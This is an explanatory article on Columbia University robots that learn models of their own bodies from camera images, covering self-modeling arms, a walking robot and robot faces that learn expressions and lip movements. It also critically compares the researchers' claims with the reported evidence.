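# Hod Lipson and Yuhang Hu's robots that learn models of their own bodies from video

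## What a robot self-model is, and what Lipson's group had built before

A robot self-model is a model of the robot's own body that its control software uses to predict what a movement will do before any motor turns. Engineers usually write this model by hand. Between 2022 and 2026, Yuhang Hu, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Columbia University in New York built several robots that instead learn it from camera images. The best known is a robot arm that they described in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February 2025 and that Columbia presented as a robot learning from its reflection.

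Lipson is a roboticist who taught at Cornell University from 2001 until he moved to Columbia in 2015, according to his Columbia Engineering faculty profile, *Hod Lipson*. He directs the Creative Machines Lab there. The lab's listed projects range from self-replicating machines to digital food, and three concern self-modeling. Hu led the later studies as Lipson's doctoral student. In 2024 Hu founded AheadForm, a company that makes lifelike robot faces, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025).

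### Why a robot needs a model of its body

A robot arm that moves flat over a table might have an upper arm and a forearm, each 30 cm long, with one motor at the shoulder and one at the elbow. This arm would have two degrees of freedom, meaning two independent ways to move. Each degree of freedom usually corresponds to one motorised joint.

The motors accept only angles. Nothing in the command "shoulder to 30 degrees, elbow to 60 degrees" mentions where the tip of the arm will end up, and the tip is what has to reach the cup. The missing link is the arm's kinematics, the relation between its joint angles and where the parts of its body are. For this arm, with the shoulder angle θ₁, the elbow angle θ₂ and distances in centimetres from the shoulder, two lines give the position of the tip:

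x = 30 cos θ₁ + 30 cos(θ₁ + θ₂)

y = 30 sin θ₁ + 30 sin(θ₁ + θ₂)

At 30 and 60 degrees, the tip is at x = 26, y = 45. To reach for something, the software has to solve the same equations backwards to find the angles that put the tip at the wanted position. Roboticists call this inverse kinematics.

These two lines cover only the tip of the arm, such as a gripper, which roboticists call the end-effector. They leave out the elbow, the thickness of the links and the motor housings. Software that relies on them alone could bring the tip to the cup but knock over a lamp with the elbow.

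For a real robot, the hand-written model is much bigger. In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023) write that engineers usually draw the robot in computer-aided design (CAD) software, write its kinematic equations and estimate its physical coefficients before anyone builds it. This is still normal practice. *Analytic Robot Self-Model* (Chen and Tan, 2026) also starts from the observation that planning and control typically rely on numbers engineers specify in advance.

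Now suppose the arm hits something and the forearm bends by 10 degrees just past the elbow. The equations still use θ₁ + θ₂, but the forearm now points 10 degrees further round, so in every pose the tip lands 5.2 cm from where the model predicts. The joint sensors still read 30 and 60 degrees, because the joints did turn to those angles. Reading the joint angles is a robot's version of proprioception, the sensing of one's own posture from within. (Walking robots often add inertial sensors, which register tilt and acceleration.) Joint sensors cannot detect a bent link between two joints, so the robot needs another source of information, such as a camera.

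Wear and repair cause the same trouble as damage, but more slowly. In Columbia Engineering's *Robots Learn How to Move By Watching Themselves*, Lipson argues for self-modeling on practical grounds, saying that a good simulator takes skilled engineers a lot of work and that a robot able to build its own can keep it up to date as its body changes.

Chen and Tan compared a learned model with a hand-specified one on a real, undamaged six-joint arm. The learned model predicted the position of the end-effector with a median error of 6.4 mm, against 11.7 mm for a calibrated version of the arm's nominal model. When the arm reached for targets, though, the nominal model was slightly more accurate on the 12 targets that both could handle, with a median error of 4.8 mm against 6.0 mm. Accuracy alone is therefore a fairly weak reason to learn a model of an intact, standard arm. The case for learning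 is stronger when the body is hard to model, unknown or changing, which are the cases Chen and Tan single out.

A robot that learns its self-model typically starts with motor babbling, making random or exploratory movements to gather data on how its body responds. For each movement the software stores a pair, for example the joint angles and the camera image taken at that moment. It then trains a neural network to predict the second item from the first. This is self-supervised learning, meaning the system trains on data it collects itself. People don't have to label where the arm is in each picture, because the recorded observation serves as the right answer. Infants seem to do something similar. By three to five months they detect the match between the limb movements they feel and the ones they see, according to the psychological work that Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) review in *Proprioceptive-visual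 correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*.

The argument for giving a robot a self-model, instead of having it learn each task directly by trial and error, is that tasks and surroundings change often while the body stays roughly the same. The robot can therefore learn its body once and reuse the result. Hu, Chen and Lipson (2022), in *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation*, compare this to a tennis player taking up badminton, who has new rules to learn but already knows how to run across a court and grip a racquet. They expect self-models to become more advantageous as robots and tasks become more complex.

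### The robots of 2006, 2019 and 2022

In 2006 Lipson, then at Cornell, built the group's first self-modeling robot with Josh Bongard and Victor Zykov. It had four legs, eight motorised joints and two tilt sensors but no camera, and it had to work out its own layout from how its body tipped when it moved.

The software began with an arbitrary movement and recorded the tilt. It then generated 15 candidate models, each a simple simulated stick figure, that could account for the reading. Next it searched for the movement for which the candidates' predictions differed most, since testing it would best separate good models from bad ones. The robot made that movement, the software revised the candidates, and the cycle repeated. After 16 movements, the software used the best model to work out how to walk forward. The real robot then carried out this gait, though less exactly than in the simulation.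 When the researchers removed part of a leg, the same process detected that the leg was shorter and produced a different gait.

The self-model was meant to reduce the number of physical movements a robot needed to recover from damage. Earlier robots recovered by trying things until something worked. Bongard told Scientific American that a planetary rover could not risk hundreds of thousands of such trials, because it might damage itself further or "fall off a cliff."

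The researchers did supply a good deal in advance. They restricted the candidates to flat arrangements of eight limbs, and after the damage they let only the sizes of the limbs vary. The robot's software chose among these candidates, using a human-written physics simulator to calculate how each would move.

The next robot, an arm with four degrees of freedom, used a neural network as its self-model instead of stick figures. Robert Kwiatkowski, a doctoral student, and Lipson had the arm move at random and record about 1,000 trajectories of 100 points each, according to *A Step Closer to Self-Aware Machines*, Columbia's announcement of the study (Evarts, 2019). After less than 35 hours of training, the model agreed with the physical arm to within about 4 cm.

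An error of four centimetres is large for picking up objects, and it showed in the tests. The robot completed a pick-and-place task every time when it recalibrated its position between steps along the path, but succeeded in 44 percent of attempts when it planned the whole movement from the self-model and carried it out without outside feedback. Kwiatkowski compared this harder version to picking up a glass of water with closed eyes. The researchers also replaced one part of the arm with a deformed, 3D-printed one. The robot detected the change and, after retraining on new data, resumed the task with little loss of performance.

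Evarts describes this robot as starting with "zero prior knowledge of physics, geometry, or motor dynamics." That is fair about the body, but people still chose what the network should predict, which was the position of the end-effector. The lab's next paper, Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues' *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (2021), presents this as the main weakness of earlier learned models. A model of the arm's tip is of little use in a crowded workspace, where any part of the arm might hit something.

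Boyuan Chen, who led that work, and his co-authors therefore changed what the network predicts. Their network takes seven numbers: the three coordinates of a point in space and the angles of the arm's four joints. It returns the signed distance from that point to the surface of the robot's body, which is zero on the surface. The software can use this to check whether the arm would touch any given point in the room at those angles. It gets the whole shape by repeating the query for many points.

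A network like this needs to train on the true shape of the body in many poses. To record those shapes, the team mounted five depth cameras around the arm, four at the sides and one above. A depth camera records the colour and distance of the surface at each pixel. For each pose, software merged the five views into a single cloud of 3D points and stored it with the joint angles.

Published accounts differ on how long this took. According to Columbia Engineering's *A Robot Learns to Imagine Itself* (2022), the announcement that accompanied publication in *Science Robotics*, the arm moved in front of the cameras for about three hours, after which the network had finished learning. But Chen and colleagues report 7,888 poses on the physical arm at around 8 seconds each, which comes to about 17 and a half hours, followed by about a day of training. The longer figures are more trustworthy because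 Chen and colleagues give the number of poses and the time for each.

The finished model was accurate to about 1 percent of the arm's workspace, the region it can move in. Learning the whole body also helped the network predict the position of the arm's tip, or end-effector. The researchers took the part of the network that processes joint angles and trained a small addition to predict this position. The error was about 0.5 cm, compared with 1.3 cm for an identical network trained from scratch.

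For the lamp problem, the researchers ran 100 simulated tasks in which the arm had to touch a ball without hitting a block 20 cm on each side. The planner found 95 paths that the self-model predicted to be free of collisions, and 92 of them were. On the physical arm they tested two kinds of change. They unplugged a motor, which left a joint stuck at 90 degrees, and in a separate test they attached a plastic stick to the end of the arm. Both times the observed shape stopped matching the predicted one, which showed that something had changed. The software then searched for the joint angles that best explained the shape the cameras recorded. With the motor unplugged, one joint kept coming out near 90 degrees whatever the command. With the stick attached, the angles matched the commands, so the change had to be in the body. About 50 new observations and eight minutes of further training were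 enough to correct the model. The researchers had assumed that only these two kinds of change could occur, and never both at once.

The method still depended on calibrating its cameras, which means working out exactly where each one stands and which way it points. The software needs this to merge the five depth images, and any mistake puts the same piece of the arm in two slightly different places. The point clouds from the real arm were very noisy, which Chen and colleagues put down to sensor errors, imperfect calibration and having so few viewpoints. They also tried standard methods for building a 3D shape from ordinary photographs, but a single scan took dozens or even hundreds of views and hours of processing.

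A ring of five calibrated depth cameras is workable around an arm bolted to a laboratory bench, but it is hard to imagine a household robot carrying one, and a walking robot would soon walk out of it. When Hu and Lipson returned to the arm with Jiong Lin, they set out to replace the five cameras with a single ordinary camera that records no depth, and to learn the same kind of model from it.

### The later studies

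Some of these papers waited years for a journal, so the order in which they appeared in print is not the order in which the group did the work. By first public release, they are:

- July 2022: the walking robot, which has 12 motorised joints and carries its camera on its own body. Hu, Chen and Lipson posted the preprint in that month, and the journal *npj Robotics* published the study in June 2025.
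- November 2023: the robot arm with a single ordinary camera. Hu, Lin and Lipson posted the preprint in that month, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study on 25 February 2025.
- March 2024: the first robot face, Emo, which has 26 motors and learned its own expressions by making random movements in front of a camera. *Science Robotics* published the study on 27 March, the day of Columbia's announcement, Evarts's *Robot, can you say ‘Cheese’?* (2024).
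- January 2026: the second robot face, also with 26 motors, which practised in front of a mirror before learning to move its lips to speech and song. Columbia announced the study, again in *Science Robotics*, on 14 January in Columbia Engineering's *A Robot Learns to Lip Sync* (2026).

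## The robot arm that learned its shape from one camera

A picture from one ordinary camera is flat, so it does not show how far away anything is. To get around this, Hu, Lin and Lipson had the robot arm turn in front of the camera, which gave them pictures of it from many sides. They used these pictures to train a neural network, the Free Form Kinematic Self-Model (FFKSM), to predict which points in space the arm fills at any given joint angles.

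### The arms and the training pictures

Hu and colleagues 3D-printed two arms, each with four motorised joints that turn from −90 to 90 degrees. Both arms have the same base, in which the first joint swings the arm left and right (yaw) and the second tilts it (pitch). They differ higher up, where their third motors are mounted at 90 degrees to each other. The team placed a fixed camera one metre away and recorded only its colour pictures, although it can also measure depth.

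During motor babbling, the software moved the joints through positions nine degrees apart. When the joints came within half a degree of their targets, the software saved a camera frame with the joint angles. If a joint didn't reach its target within a second, the software treated this as a collision and stopped moving the arm that way. The team collected 12,000 frames and used 10,000 for training and validation and 2,000 for testing.

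The software then reduced each frame to a silhouette of 100 by 100 pixels, where 1 means arm and 0 means background. The team had painted the arms black and blue and put them in front of a plain background, so simple colour thresholds could separate the two. With the camera's 42-degree field of view, one pixel covers a little under 8 mm at the distance of the arm.

### Turning the arm instead of moving the camera

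By turning the first two joints, the team could get views of the arm from many sides with a fixed camera. Against a plain background, turning the base 30 degrees clockwise, seen from above, gives the same picture as moving the camera 30 degrees anticlockwise around a still arm.

The model makes this conversion with a formula:

X′ = (R_pitch(A₁) R_yaw(A₀))⁻¹ X

Here X is a point in the room, and A₀ and A₁ are the angles of the first two joints. R_yaw and R_pitch are matrices that rotate a point around the axes of those joints, and the exponent −1 means the formula undoes the rotations. For example, if the base turns by 90 degrees, a spot on the arm that was 10 cm along the x-axis moves to 10 cm along the y-axis, and the formula turns it back. The network therefore receives the same coordinates for that spot however the first two joints turn, and only has to learn the effect of the last two.

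The formula contains rotations but no shifts, so it is correct only if the axes of the two joints cross at the origin of the software's coordinate system. The team designed the base so that the axes cross, and aimed the camera at the crossing point.

### From a point in space to a pixel

The FFKSM consists of three small networks. The coordinates encoder takes the three coordinates of the rotated point X′, and the kinematic encoder takes the angles of the last two joints. The software first expands each input into sines and cosines at five frequencies, which helps such networks learn fine detail. Each encoder returns 128 numbers. The predictive module takes all 256 numbers and returns the point's density and visibility. The whole model takes up 333 KB, compared with 1.1 MB for the five-camera model of 2022.

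Density indicates whether the arm fills the point. The software calculates it from a raw network output, B:

density = 1 − exp(−ReLU(B))

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so any negative B gives a density of exactly 0, meaning empty space. As B grows, the density approaches 1.

Visibility is how much a point affects the image. The model needs it because a camera records only the near side of the arm. Points inside the arm or on its far side have a high density but should add almost nothing to the image.

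To predict a pixel, the software follows a straight line, or ray, from the camera through that pixel. It queries 64 points along the ray, multiplies density by visibility at each one and adds up the results. Here is the calculation with four invented points instead of 64:

| Point on the ray | B | Density | Visibility | Density × visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty air in front of the arm | −1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
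| Front surface of the arm | 2 | 0.865 | 0.9 | 0.778 |
| Inside the arm | 3 | 0.950 | 0.1 | 0.095 |
| Empty air behind the arm | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The predicted pixel is the sum of the last column, 0.873. If the pixel in the real silhouette is 1, the prediction is off by 0.127 and the squared error is 0.016. The loss is the average squared error over all 10,000 pixels, and training reduces it step by step.

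The network has to find a 3D shape that produces the right silhouettes from many sides at once, without being given the arm's true shape. Most wrong shapes fail to match all the silhouettes.

The method adapts neural radiance fields (NeRF), a technique for reconstructing a 3D scene from photographs taken from many viewpoints. Researchers train a network on the photographs to take a point in space and return its colour and density. Hu and colleagues dropped the colour output and added the joint angles as an input. The FFKSM's network also outputs each point's visibility directly, whereas NeRF software calculates it from the densities in front of the point.

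The team also tried two versions of NeRF's own rendering formulas, and both produced only black images. This is fairly weak evidence against the formulas, because the FFKSM also tended to produce black images early in training. Most of each silhouette image is background, so an all-black prediction has a low error. To get past this, the team restarted runs that got stuck and trained on only the central 50 by 50 pixels for the first 200 iterations.

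Methods more closely related to NeRF have worked on robots. Lipson's lab posted one, *High-Degrees-of-Freedom Dynamic Neural Fields for Robot Self-Modeling and Motion Planning* (Schulze and Lipson, 2023), a month before the FFKSM. Chen, Gao and colleagues later trained a humanoid's self-model on silhouettes, using a NeRF-style calculation limited to the part of each ray where the robot's body could be.

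### Reaching, avoiding obstacles and adapting to a bent link

One of the arms had a blue ball as its end-effector. For reaching tasks, the team trained the model further on images that showed only the blue pixels. This version predicts which points the ball fills, and the average of those points gives the ball's position.

The software can then search for the joint angles that bring the ball to a target. It calculates how a small change in each angle would move the predicted position, adjusts the angles to bring it closer to the target, and repeats this up to 1,000 times. This gradient search solves the inverse kinematics problem without hand-written equations for the position of the tip. The team used it to trace a widening two-turn spiral, divided into 1,000 target points. When several sets of angles would reach a target, the software picked the one closest to the previous pose.

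The team gave the software the position and size of each obstacle. A standard path planner, called a rapidly exploring random tree, then built a route from many small movements. It used the whole-body model to reject any pose in which part of the arm would enter an obstacle, and the ball model to steer the search towards the target.

To imitate damage, the team replaced a link of the arm with a bent, 3D-printed one. As with the five-camera arm, the damage showed up as a mismatch between what the camera recorded and what the model predicted. The team then trained the model further on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 new frames and plotted how the mismatch shrank. In Columbia's press release, Hu imagines a home robot that detects that its arm is bent, adjusts how it moves and keeps working. The experiment covers detecting the damage and updating the model, but Hu and colleagues describe no reaching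 or planning test with the bent arm.

### How accurate the model is

The team measured accuracy only on images. For the 2,000 test frames, they compared the FFKSM's predictions with two simple alternatives: a random training image, and the training image with the most similar joint angles (the nearest neighbour). The FFKSM had the lowest error for both arms and for the end-effector alone.

An outside group, Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra (2025), reran the original code on the original data in *Robust Visual Embodiment* and reproduced the results. They also printed their own four-joint arm, on which the error was slightly higher. They report a mean squared error of 0.028 for random images and 0.010 for the nearest neighbour. For the FFKSM, they report 0.0061 to 0.0064 after adding noise to the pictures and filtering it out, which they describe as close to the result on clean pictures.

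Rezvani and colleagues define their measure as an error between 3D points, but the two simple alternatives return images, so the reported errors are presumably between images. On a silhouette of 10,000 pixels, they would amount to about 280 completely wrong pixels for a random image, 100 for the nearest neighbour and just over 60 for the FFKSM. The FFKSM is clearly better than looking up the most similar pose, but not by a huge margin.

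Hu and colleagues report no 3D error for the physical arm. They give no tracking error for the spiral and no success rate for the obstacle task, so the evidence for both is video and still pictures. One hint of the arm's accuracy is that the gradient search stopped at a mean squared error of 0.0001. If the coordinates are in metres, as the size of the arm suggests, the predicted tip could be up to 1.7 cm from the target at that point, not counting any error in the model itself.

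Hu and colleagues list the reliance on 2D images as a limitation and explain that they could not measure the arm's 3D shape without other equipment. But the position of the tip is much easier to measure than a whole shape. Chen and Tan measured it on their real arm with a 38 mm square marker and an external camera.

The missing figure matters because a model can match images well and still get the kinematics wrong. Chen and Tan showed this with two models of a simulated seven-joint arm that differed only in their joint axes. They estimated one set of axes from images and calculated the other from measured positions of the end-effector. The two models' images were almost equally good, 0.55 decibels apart on a standard measure of image quality. But the mean error in the end-effector's position was 34.2 mm with the axes estimated from images and 2.5 mm with the axes calculated from measured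 positions. The FFKSM is a different kind of model, so these numbers do not apply to it, but it might have the same problem because it learns the last two joints from images alone.

The humanoid built by Chen, Gao and colleagues is a rough guide to what a related model can do, since it also learned density and visibility from one fixed camera. In 50 attempts to touch a small lamp, its hand came within 51 mm of the target on average, and 44 attempts got within the 100 mm that counted as success. An arm with four joints is easier to model than a humanoid with 29, so the FFKSM could well be more accurate.

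### What the researchers supplied in advance

In their abstract, Hu and colleagues describe the method as "eliminating the need for extensive real-world data collection and kinematic priors." Kinematic priors are facts about how the joints move the body that people give the model before it learns. The team did supply several things:

- the axes of the first two joints, which are part of the rotation formula
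- the camera's position relative to the robot and its optical parameters, which the software needs to work out which points lie on each pixel's ray
- the joint angles, which sensors in the arm measured
- a painted robot, a plain background and colour thresholds that people had chosen
- for path planning, the position and size of every obstacle

Joint-angle readings are standard on robot arms, and a fixed camera needs measuring only once. The rotation formula is a more serious exception to the claim that the method needs no kinematic priors, because it is a hand-written kinematic equation for half of the arm's joints. The claim is true only of the other half, for which the team gave the model neither the lengths and shapes of the links nor the axes of the joints. The same method learned two different arms.

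The formula also limits which robots and damage the method can handle. An arm whose first two axes do not cross would need a different formula. If a collision bent the base, more training could not fully correct the model, because the first two joint angles enter it only through the formula. The team's test used a bent link and left the base unchanged.

The plain background is probably the easiest requirement to remove. Rezvani and colleagues tested the colour thresholds with leaves, pigeons and a cluttered laboratory as backgrounds. They scored the extracted silhouettes by dividing the area they shared with the true silhouettes by the total area the two covered, so a perfect match scores 1. The colour thresholds scored between 0.15 and 0.25, while a neural network trained to pick out the robot scored between 0.67 and 0.71 on the same backgrounds. Extracting the silhouette is a separate step,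 so a better method can replace the thresholds without changing the FFKSM.

The arm learned from 12,000 separate pictures taken by one camera, and it had to move to a new pose for each picture. If every move took the full second that the software allowed, collecting them would take three hours and 20 minutes. In its press release, Columbia Engineering writes that the robot learned from "just a short video clip from a single regular camera." The single camera is accurate, but "short" describes only how long the pictures would last as a video, which is less than seven minutes at 30 frames per second. The five-camera arm of 2022 learned from 7,888 poses, so the new method needs fewer cameras and less calibration, but not fewer poses.

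### Two other ways to learn a body from images

In June 2025, four months after the arm study came out, the journal *Nature* published a system called Neural Jacobian Fields from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The FFKSM predicts where the body will be at given joint angles. The MIT system starts from the current camera image and predicts how each point on the robot will move if the motor commands change slightly:

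δx = J(x, I) δu

Here δu is the change in the commands and δx is the resulting movement of the point x. The Jacobian, J, is a table of numbers relating the two, which a neural network computes from the image I. The controller needs no joint-angle readings, so it suits soft robots, which bend throughout their bodies instead of at joints. But it needs video of the robot throughout the movement to correct the commands about 12 times a second.

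Training took more equipment than it did for the FFKSM. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying 3D Representation and Control of Diverse Robots with a Single Camera*, recorded two to three hours of random movements with 12 calibrated depth cameras. After training, the system needed only one ordinary camera. A $270 robot arm with a lot of play in its joints reached its target positions with an average error of less than 6 mm, and a rigid robot hand had fingertip errors of less than 4 mm. The system has no sense of touch, and researchers have to retrain it for each new robot, according to MIT EECS's *Robot, know thyself* (2025).

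The other method is closer to the FFKSM in purpose, since it also predicts the body from joint angles. *Self-Modeling Robots by Photographing* (Hu, Yu and Tan, 2024) uses Gaussian splatting, which represents an object as thousands of small coloured ellipsoids. The first author is Kejun Hu of Sun Yat-sen University, not Yuhang Hu. The software groups the ellipsoids into "bones", and a network predicts how each bone moves when the joints turn. The study appeared in a journal in November 2025 as *Learning high-fidelity robot self-model with articulated 3D Gaussian splatting*.

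Hu, Yu and Tan used about 1,100 pictures of a real four-joint arm in varied poses, plus photographs of the arm at rest. This is far fewer than 12,000, and the model also captures the robot's colours and surface patterns. Nobody had to supply joint axes or paint the robot. But the method needs pictures from several viewpoints with known camera positions, and someone has to choose the number of bones in advance. Hu, Yu and Tan measured accuracy mainly by comparing images, as the Columbia team did, and showed reaching and obstacle avoidance as demonstrations.

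They also criticise the FFKSM, writing that such methods only render images of the robot and do not build a full model of its shape. This is too harsh as a description of the design, because the FFKSM returns a density for any point in space and the path planner depends on those densities. But Hu, Lin and Lipson checked the 3D shape only by eye, against a CAD model of the arm.

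## The walking robot and the robot faces

Unlike the arm, the walking robot of Hu, Chen and Lipson carries its own camera, which points outward at the ground and never films the robot's body. The robot learns a self-model that predicts how its body will move rather than describing the body's shape. The model relies mainly on how the camera's view changes when the motors turn.

### How the walking robot chooses an action

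If you film the floor ahead of you while walking, the tiles slide down the picture, and when you turn left, they swing to the right. The video shows how you moved even though you are not in it. The walking robot relies on the same effect.

Its self-model is a neural network that takes five camera frames and 12 motor commands, one for each joint, and predicts how those commands would change the robot's position and orientation. One frame would not be enough, because it shows the ground but not how fast the robot is moving over it. Speed matters because the same push from a leg affects a robot that is standing still differently from one that is already tipping over. A model that accounts for speed and force describes the robot's dynamics. The FFKSM covers only kinematics, so it gives the same output for the same joint angles however fast the arm is moving.

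To make the robot walk, the software tests commands on the model before sending any to the motors. About five times a second, it has the network predict the results of 100 candidate actions and carries out the one that best suits the task. In an invented example, one candidate would move the robot 2 cm forward and turn it 10 degrees to the left, and another would move it 1.5 cm forward without turning it. The software would pick the first to turn left and the second to walk straight. Only the rule for scoring the predictions changes between tasks, which is why Hu and colleagues call the model task-agnostic.

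### Training in a simulator and recovering from a cut leg

Hu and colleagues write in their abstract that the robot learns "without any prior knowledge of robot morphology, kinematics, or task." The network does start without this knowledge, but it trained in a simulator that the team built from the robot's CAD data and measured masses. In a simulator, falls do no damage and the software can measure exactly how far the robot has moved, but building this one took much of the engineering work that Lipson hopes self-modeling will save.

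The comparisons meant to show what the camera contributes also come from simulation. In the March 2024 version of their preprint, Hu and colleagues compared the model's prediction errors with those of a version without vision and a version with an inertial sensor. These errors don't account for anything the simulator gets wrong, which for a walking robot might include slipping feet. On the physical robot, each method had three trials, which is enough to show that a method can work but not to tell a small advantage from luck.

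Damage is a better test of self-modeling, because a robot with a cut leg no longer matches its design data. In the preprint, the robot recovered after about 30 minutes and 7,000 steps. The steps are presumably rounds of motor commands, not paces, since 7,000 rounds at five a second would take about 23 minutes.

A neural network requires fewer assumptions about the body than the stick-figure models of 2006 did, but far more data. Collecting that data is fine in a laboratory, but making thousands of movements with a damaged leg would be a serious risk for a planetary rover.

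### Forward and inverse self-models

The walking robot has a forward model, which predicts the result of a command. *The Role of Autobiographical Memory in the Development of a Robot Self*, a paper about a humanoid called iCub, describes a common use of such models. The software sends each command to the model and the motors at the same time, compares the predicted result with the real one, and uses the difference to correct the movement.

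An inverse model does the reverse, taking a desired result and returning a command that should produce it. A robot face needs an inverse model because its software is given a target expression and has to find the motor positions. The same babbling data can train either kind of model, since either the command or the image in each recorded pair can serve as the input.

The inverse problem is harder because several commands can have the same result. For example, the tip of the two-link arm from the beginning is at x = 26, y = 45 when the shoulder is at 30 degrees and the elbow at 60. Setting the shoulder to 90 and the elbow to −60 puts the tip at the same spot, with the elbow bent the other way. A network trained on both examples might output their average, 60 and 0 degrees, which would straighten the arm and make its tip miss the target by 8 cm.

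The walking robot avoids this problem because its software searches for a command, testing 100 on the forward model and picking one, so it never averages two good answers into a bad one. The arm's software also searches, by adjusting the joint angles step by step. Both searches have to run the model many times for each movement. An inverse network returns a command straight away, which suits a face that has to keep up with a conversation.

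Hu and colleagues call both the forward and inverse networks self-models. Only the forward kind is a self-model in the strict sense of a model that predicts what a movement will do. An inverse model also contains knowledge of the body, but the software cannot use it to predict what would happen if a particular motor turned.

### Emo and the early smile

Emo, the 2024 robot face, uses an inverse model to smile at the same moment as a person. A robot that waits for a smile before copying it is noticeably late. *Human-robot facial coexpression* (2024) reports that Emo could predict a smile about 839 milliseconds in advance, which left time to move its motors.

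*Data and trained models for: Human-robot facial co-expression* (Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes the system's two networks. One takes nine successive frames of a person's face, each reduced to the positions of 113 landmarks, and predicts where the landmarks will be in the coming expression. The other takes landmarks and returns motor commands for Emo's face. Only the second is a model of the robot's own body. The team trained it on pairs of commands and camera images from motor babbling. To keep the model small, they used only symmetrical expressions, which excluded winks and lopsided smiles.

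The first network learned from nearly 800 videos of people, according to Science News' *This robot can tell when you're about to smile — and smile back*. Jack (2024) explains in *Teaching robots the art of human social synchrony* that it works from early facial movements, such as the corners of the mouth starting to rise. It therefore does not detect an intention before anything shows on the face.

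Rachael Jack, a psychologist at the University of Glasgow, calls the approach simple and elegant but points out that its success depends on how people perceive it. Even if Emo predicts a smile accurately, people may not like how quickly it smiles back. Jack suggests varying the timing and parts of Emo's expressions and measuring how much people trust or engage with the robot.

### How the second face learned to move its lips

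Speaking is harder than smiling because the mouth has to form a new shape many times a second. The second face's mouth has ten degrees of freedom: four at the corners of the lips, three in the upper lip, two in the lower lip and one in the jaw. The mechanism can both push and pull the silicone skin, whereas the cables in many older robot faces can only pull.

In *Learning realistic lip motions for humanoid face robots*, Hu, Lin and colleagues (2026) began with motor babbling and recorded 20,000 frames of the moving face, each with its motor command. The recordings included many mouth shapes the robot could make but did not link them to sounds.

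That information came from an existing program called Wav2Lip, which produces video of a face whose lips match a recording of speech. The team turned text into speech with a voice synthesiser, then used Wav2Lip to combine the speech with footage of the robot into a synthetic video of its face appearing to talk. They still had to find motor commands that would make the real face look like the one in the video.

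The team trained a network called a variational autoencoder to compress each image to 16 numbers, because comparing the real and synthetic videos pixel by pixel would be clumsy. One half, the encoder, compresses the image, and the other half tries to rebuild it from the numbers. The better the rebuilt image, the more of the important detail the numbers contain. The team trained the network first on the 20,000 real frames, then on a mixture of real frames and 5,173 synthetic ones, so that similar mouths would get similar numbers whether the video was real or synthetic.

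For each synthetic frame, the software then found the real frame whose 16 numbers were closest by straight-line distance, and saved that frame's command. The team repeated this process four times, adding random noise for variety. With each round, the commands in the data moved from random grimaces towards the movements of speech.

Looking up each frame separately can make a face jitter, because two neighbouring frames may match recordings with quite different motor positions. The team therefore trained a final network, the facial action transformer, to produce the commands. It takes the two previous motor commands and the 16 numbers for each of two target frames, and returns the next two commands. The previous commands help keep the new ones close to the motors' current positions. The team trained the network on the 20,000 real frames and the same frames in reverse order.

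Hu and colleagues write that the method removes the need for "predefined kinematic models or explicit control algorithms." Nobody wrote equations for the skin, which would be very difficult to do. But the team did add a penalty for closing the lips too loosely on sounds such as "b", "p" and "m", and chose the three motors it applies to. They also restricted the babbling to movements relevant to speech.

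The robot also relied on an existing model, Wav2Lip, to link sounds to mouth shapes. It learned from its own recordings how to make its face match a given picture. Columbia Engineering writes that the robot learned to imitate human lips "by watching hours of YouTube videos," but the published method contains no such step.

### Measured errors and the survey

To test the method, the team had the robot speak three English sentences written by ChatGPT. They compressed each frame of the real robot and of the synthetic target video to 16 numbers and calculated the mean squared error between the two. They compared the method with several alternatives, and put three of the candidates to a survey:

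| Method | Error, averaged over the three sentences | Share of survey choices |
|---|---|---|
| Learned method | 0.013 | 62.5% |
| Video shifted by 0.033 seconds | 0.053 | not included |
| Video shifted by 0.5 seconds | 0.320 | not included |
| Recorded frame with the most similar facial landmarks | 0.387 | 14.4% |
| Random commands from the recordings | 0.554 | not included |
| Jaw opens with the loudness of the speech | 0.739 | 23.2% |

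The learned method's error is about a thirtieth of the landmark method's, but the comparison favours the learned method. The test measures error in the same 16 numbers that the facial action transformer works from, so it scores the transformer on what it was trained to do. The alternatives follow landmarks or loudness, so they would score worse even if their lips looked fine to a person.

The survey suggests that this matters, because people's preferences among the weaker methods evidently did not match the ranking by error. Moving the jaw according to the loudness of the speech produced the largest error, larger even than random commands, yet more people chose it than chose the landmark method.

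The survey is therefore better evidence that the method works. Through an Amazon service, the team recruited 1,300 people to judge one short clip each. They saw a synthetic video of the robot's face and three recordings of the real robot, one for each method, and picked the recording that matched best. Random guessing would have given each method about a third of the votes. The learned method got 812 of the 1,300 votes and came first on all 13 clips, with 54 to 72 percent on each. The team made the synthetic videos with a different program, Heygem, so the method did not win simply by copying patterns specific to Wav2Lip.

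But the two competitors were weak. Hu and colleagues describe earlier robots whose designers programmed a mouth movement for each speech sound, but the survey included none of them. The researchers say they wanted to show progress over simpler methods, not prove a particular level of realism. The survey question was also narrower than Jack's, since a person can pick the best match of three and still find all three unpleasant to talk to.

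The robot also spoke 11 languages, and its errors in the ten other than English fell within the range of its English errors. This is encouraging because the training speech was mainly English. But the team used only one test sentence per language and measured the error in the same 16 numbers. The survey participants judged only English.

Lipson told Columbia Engineering that the robot had particular trouble with hard sounds like "B" and with sounds that need puckered lips, such as "W". The trouble with "B" is a bit surprising given the special penalty for open lips, and it seems to conflict with the paper's statement that the robot accurately closes its lips for words like "blue". People begin to shape their lips 80 to 300 milliseconds before a sound, and Hu and colleagues expect that training on matched sound, video and motor data would improve the robot's timing.

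Other groups are also working on robot faces that learn. *Awakening Facial Emotional Expressions in Human-Robot* (2025) presents Rena, a face with 25 degrees of freedom, and criticises some self-supervised systems for learning inefficiently and doing little about the uncanny valley, the unease people feel at a face that is almost human. It reports better results than existing self-supervised methods at copying expressions, a different task from moving the lips in time with speech.

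### The risk of emotional manipulation

Hu and colleagues warn that people could use such faces to win the trust of unsuspecting users, especially children and the elderly. They write that even robots built with good intentions might create emotional bonds that damage normal social relationships. They ask designers to guard against manipulation and misplaced trust, and say people with cognitive decline are among those most at risk.

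They propose uses in education, cognitive stimulation and elder care, so the people they hope to help are largely the ones they worry about. Only 21 of their survey's 1,300 participants were over 45, so it provides little evidence of how older people respond.

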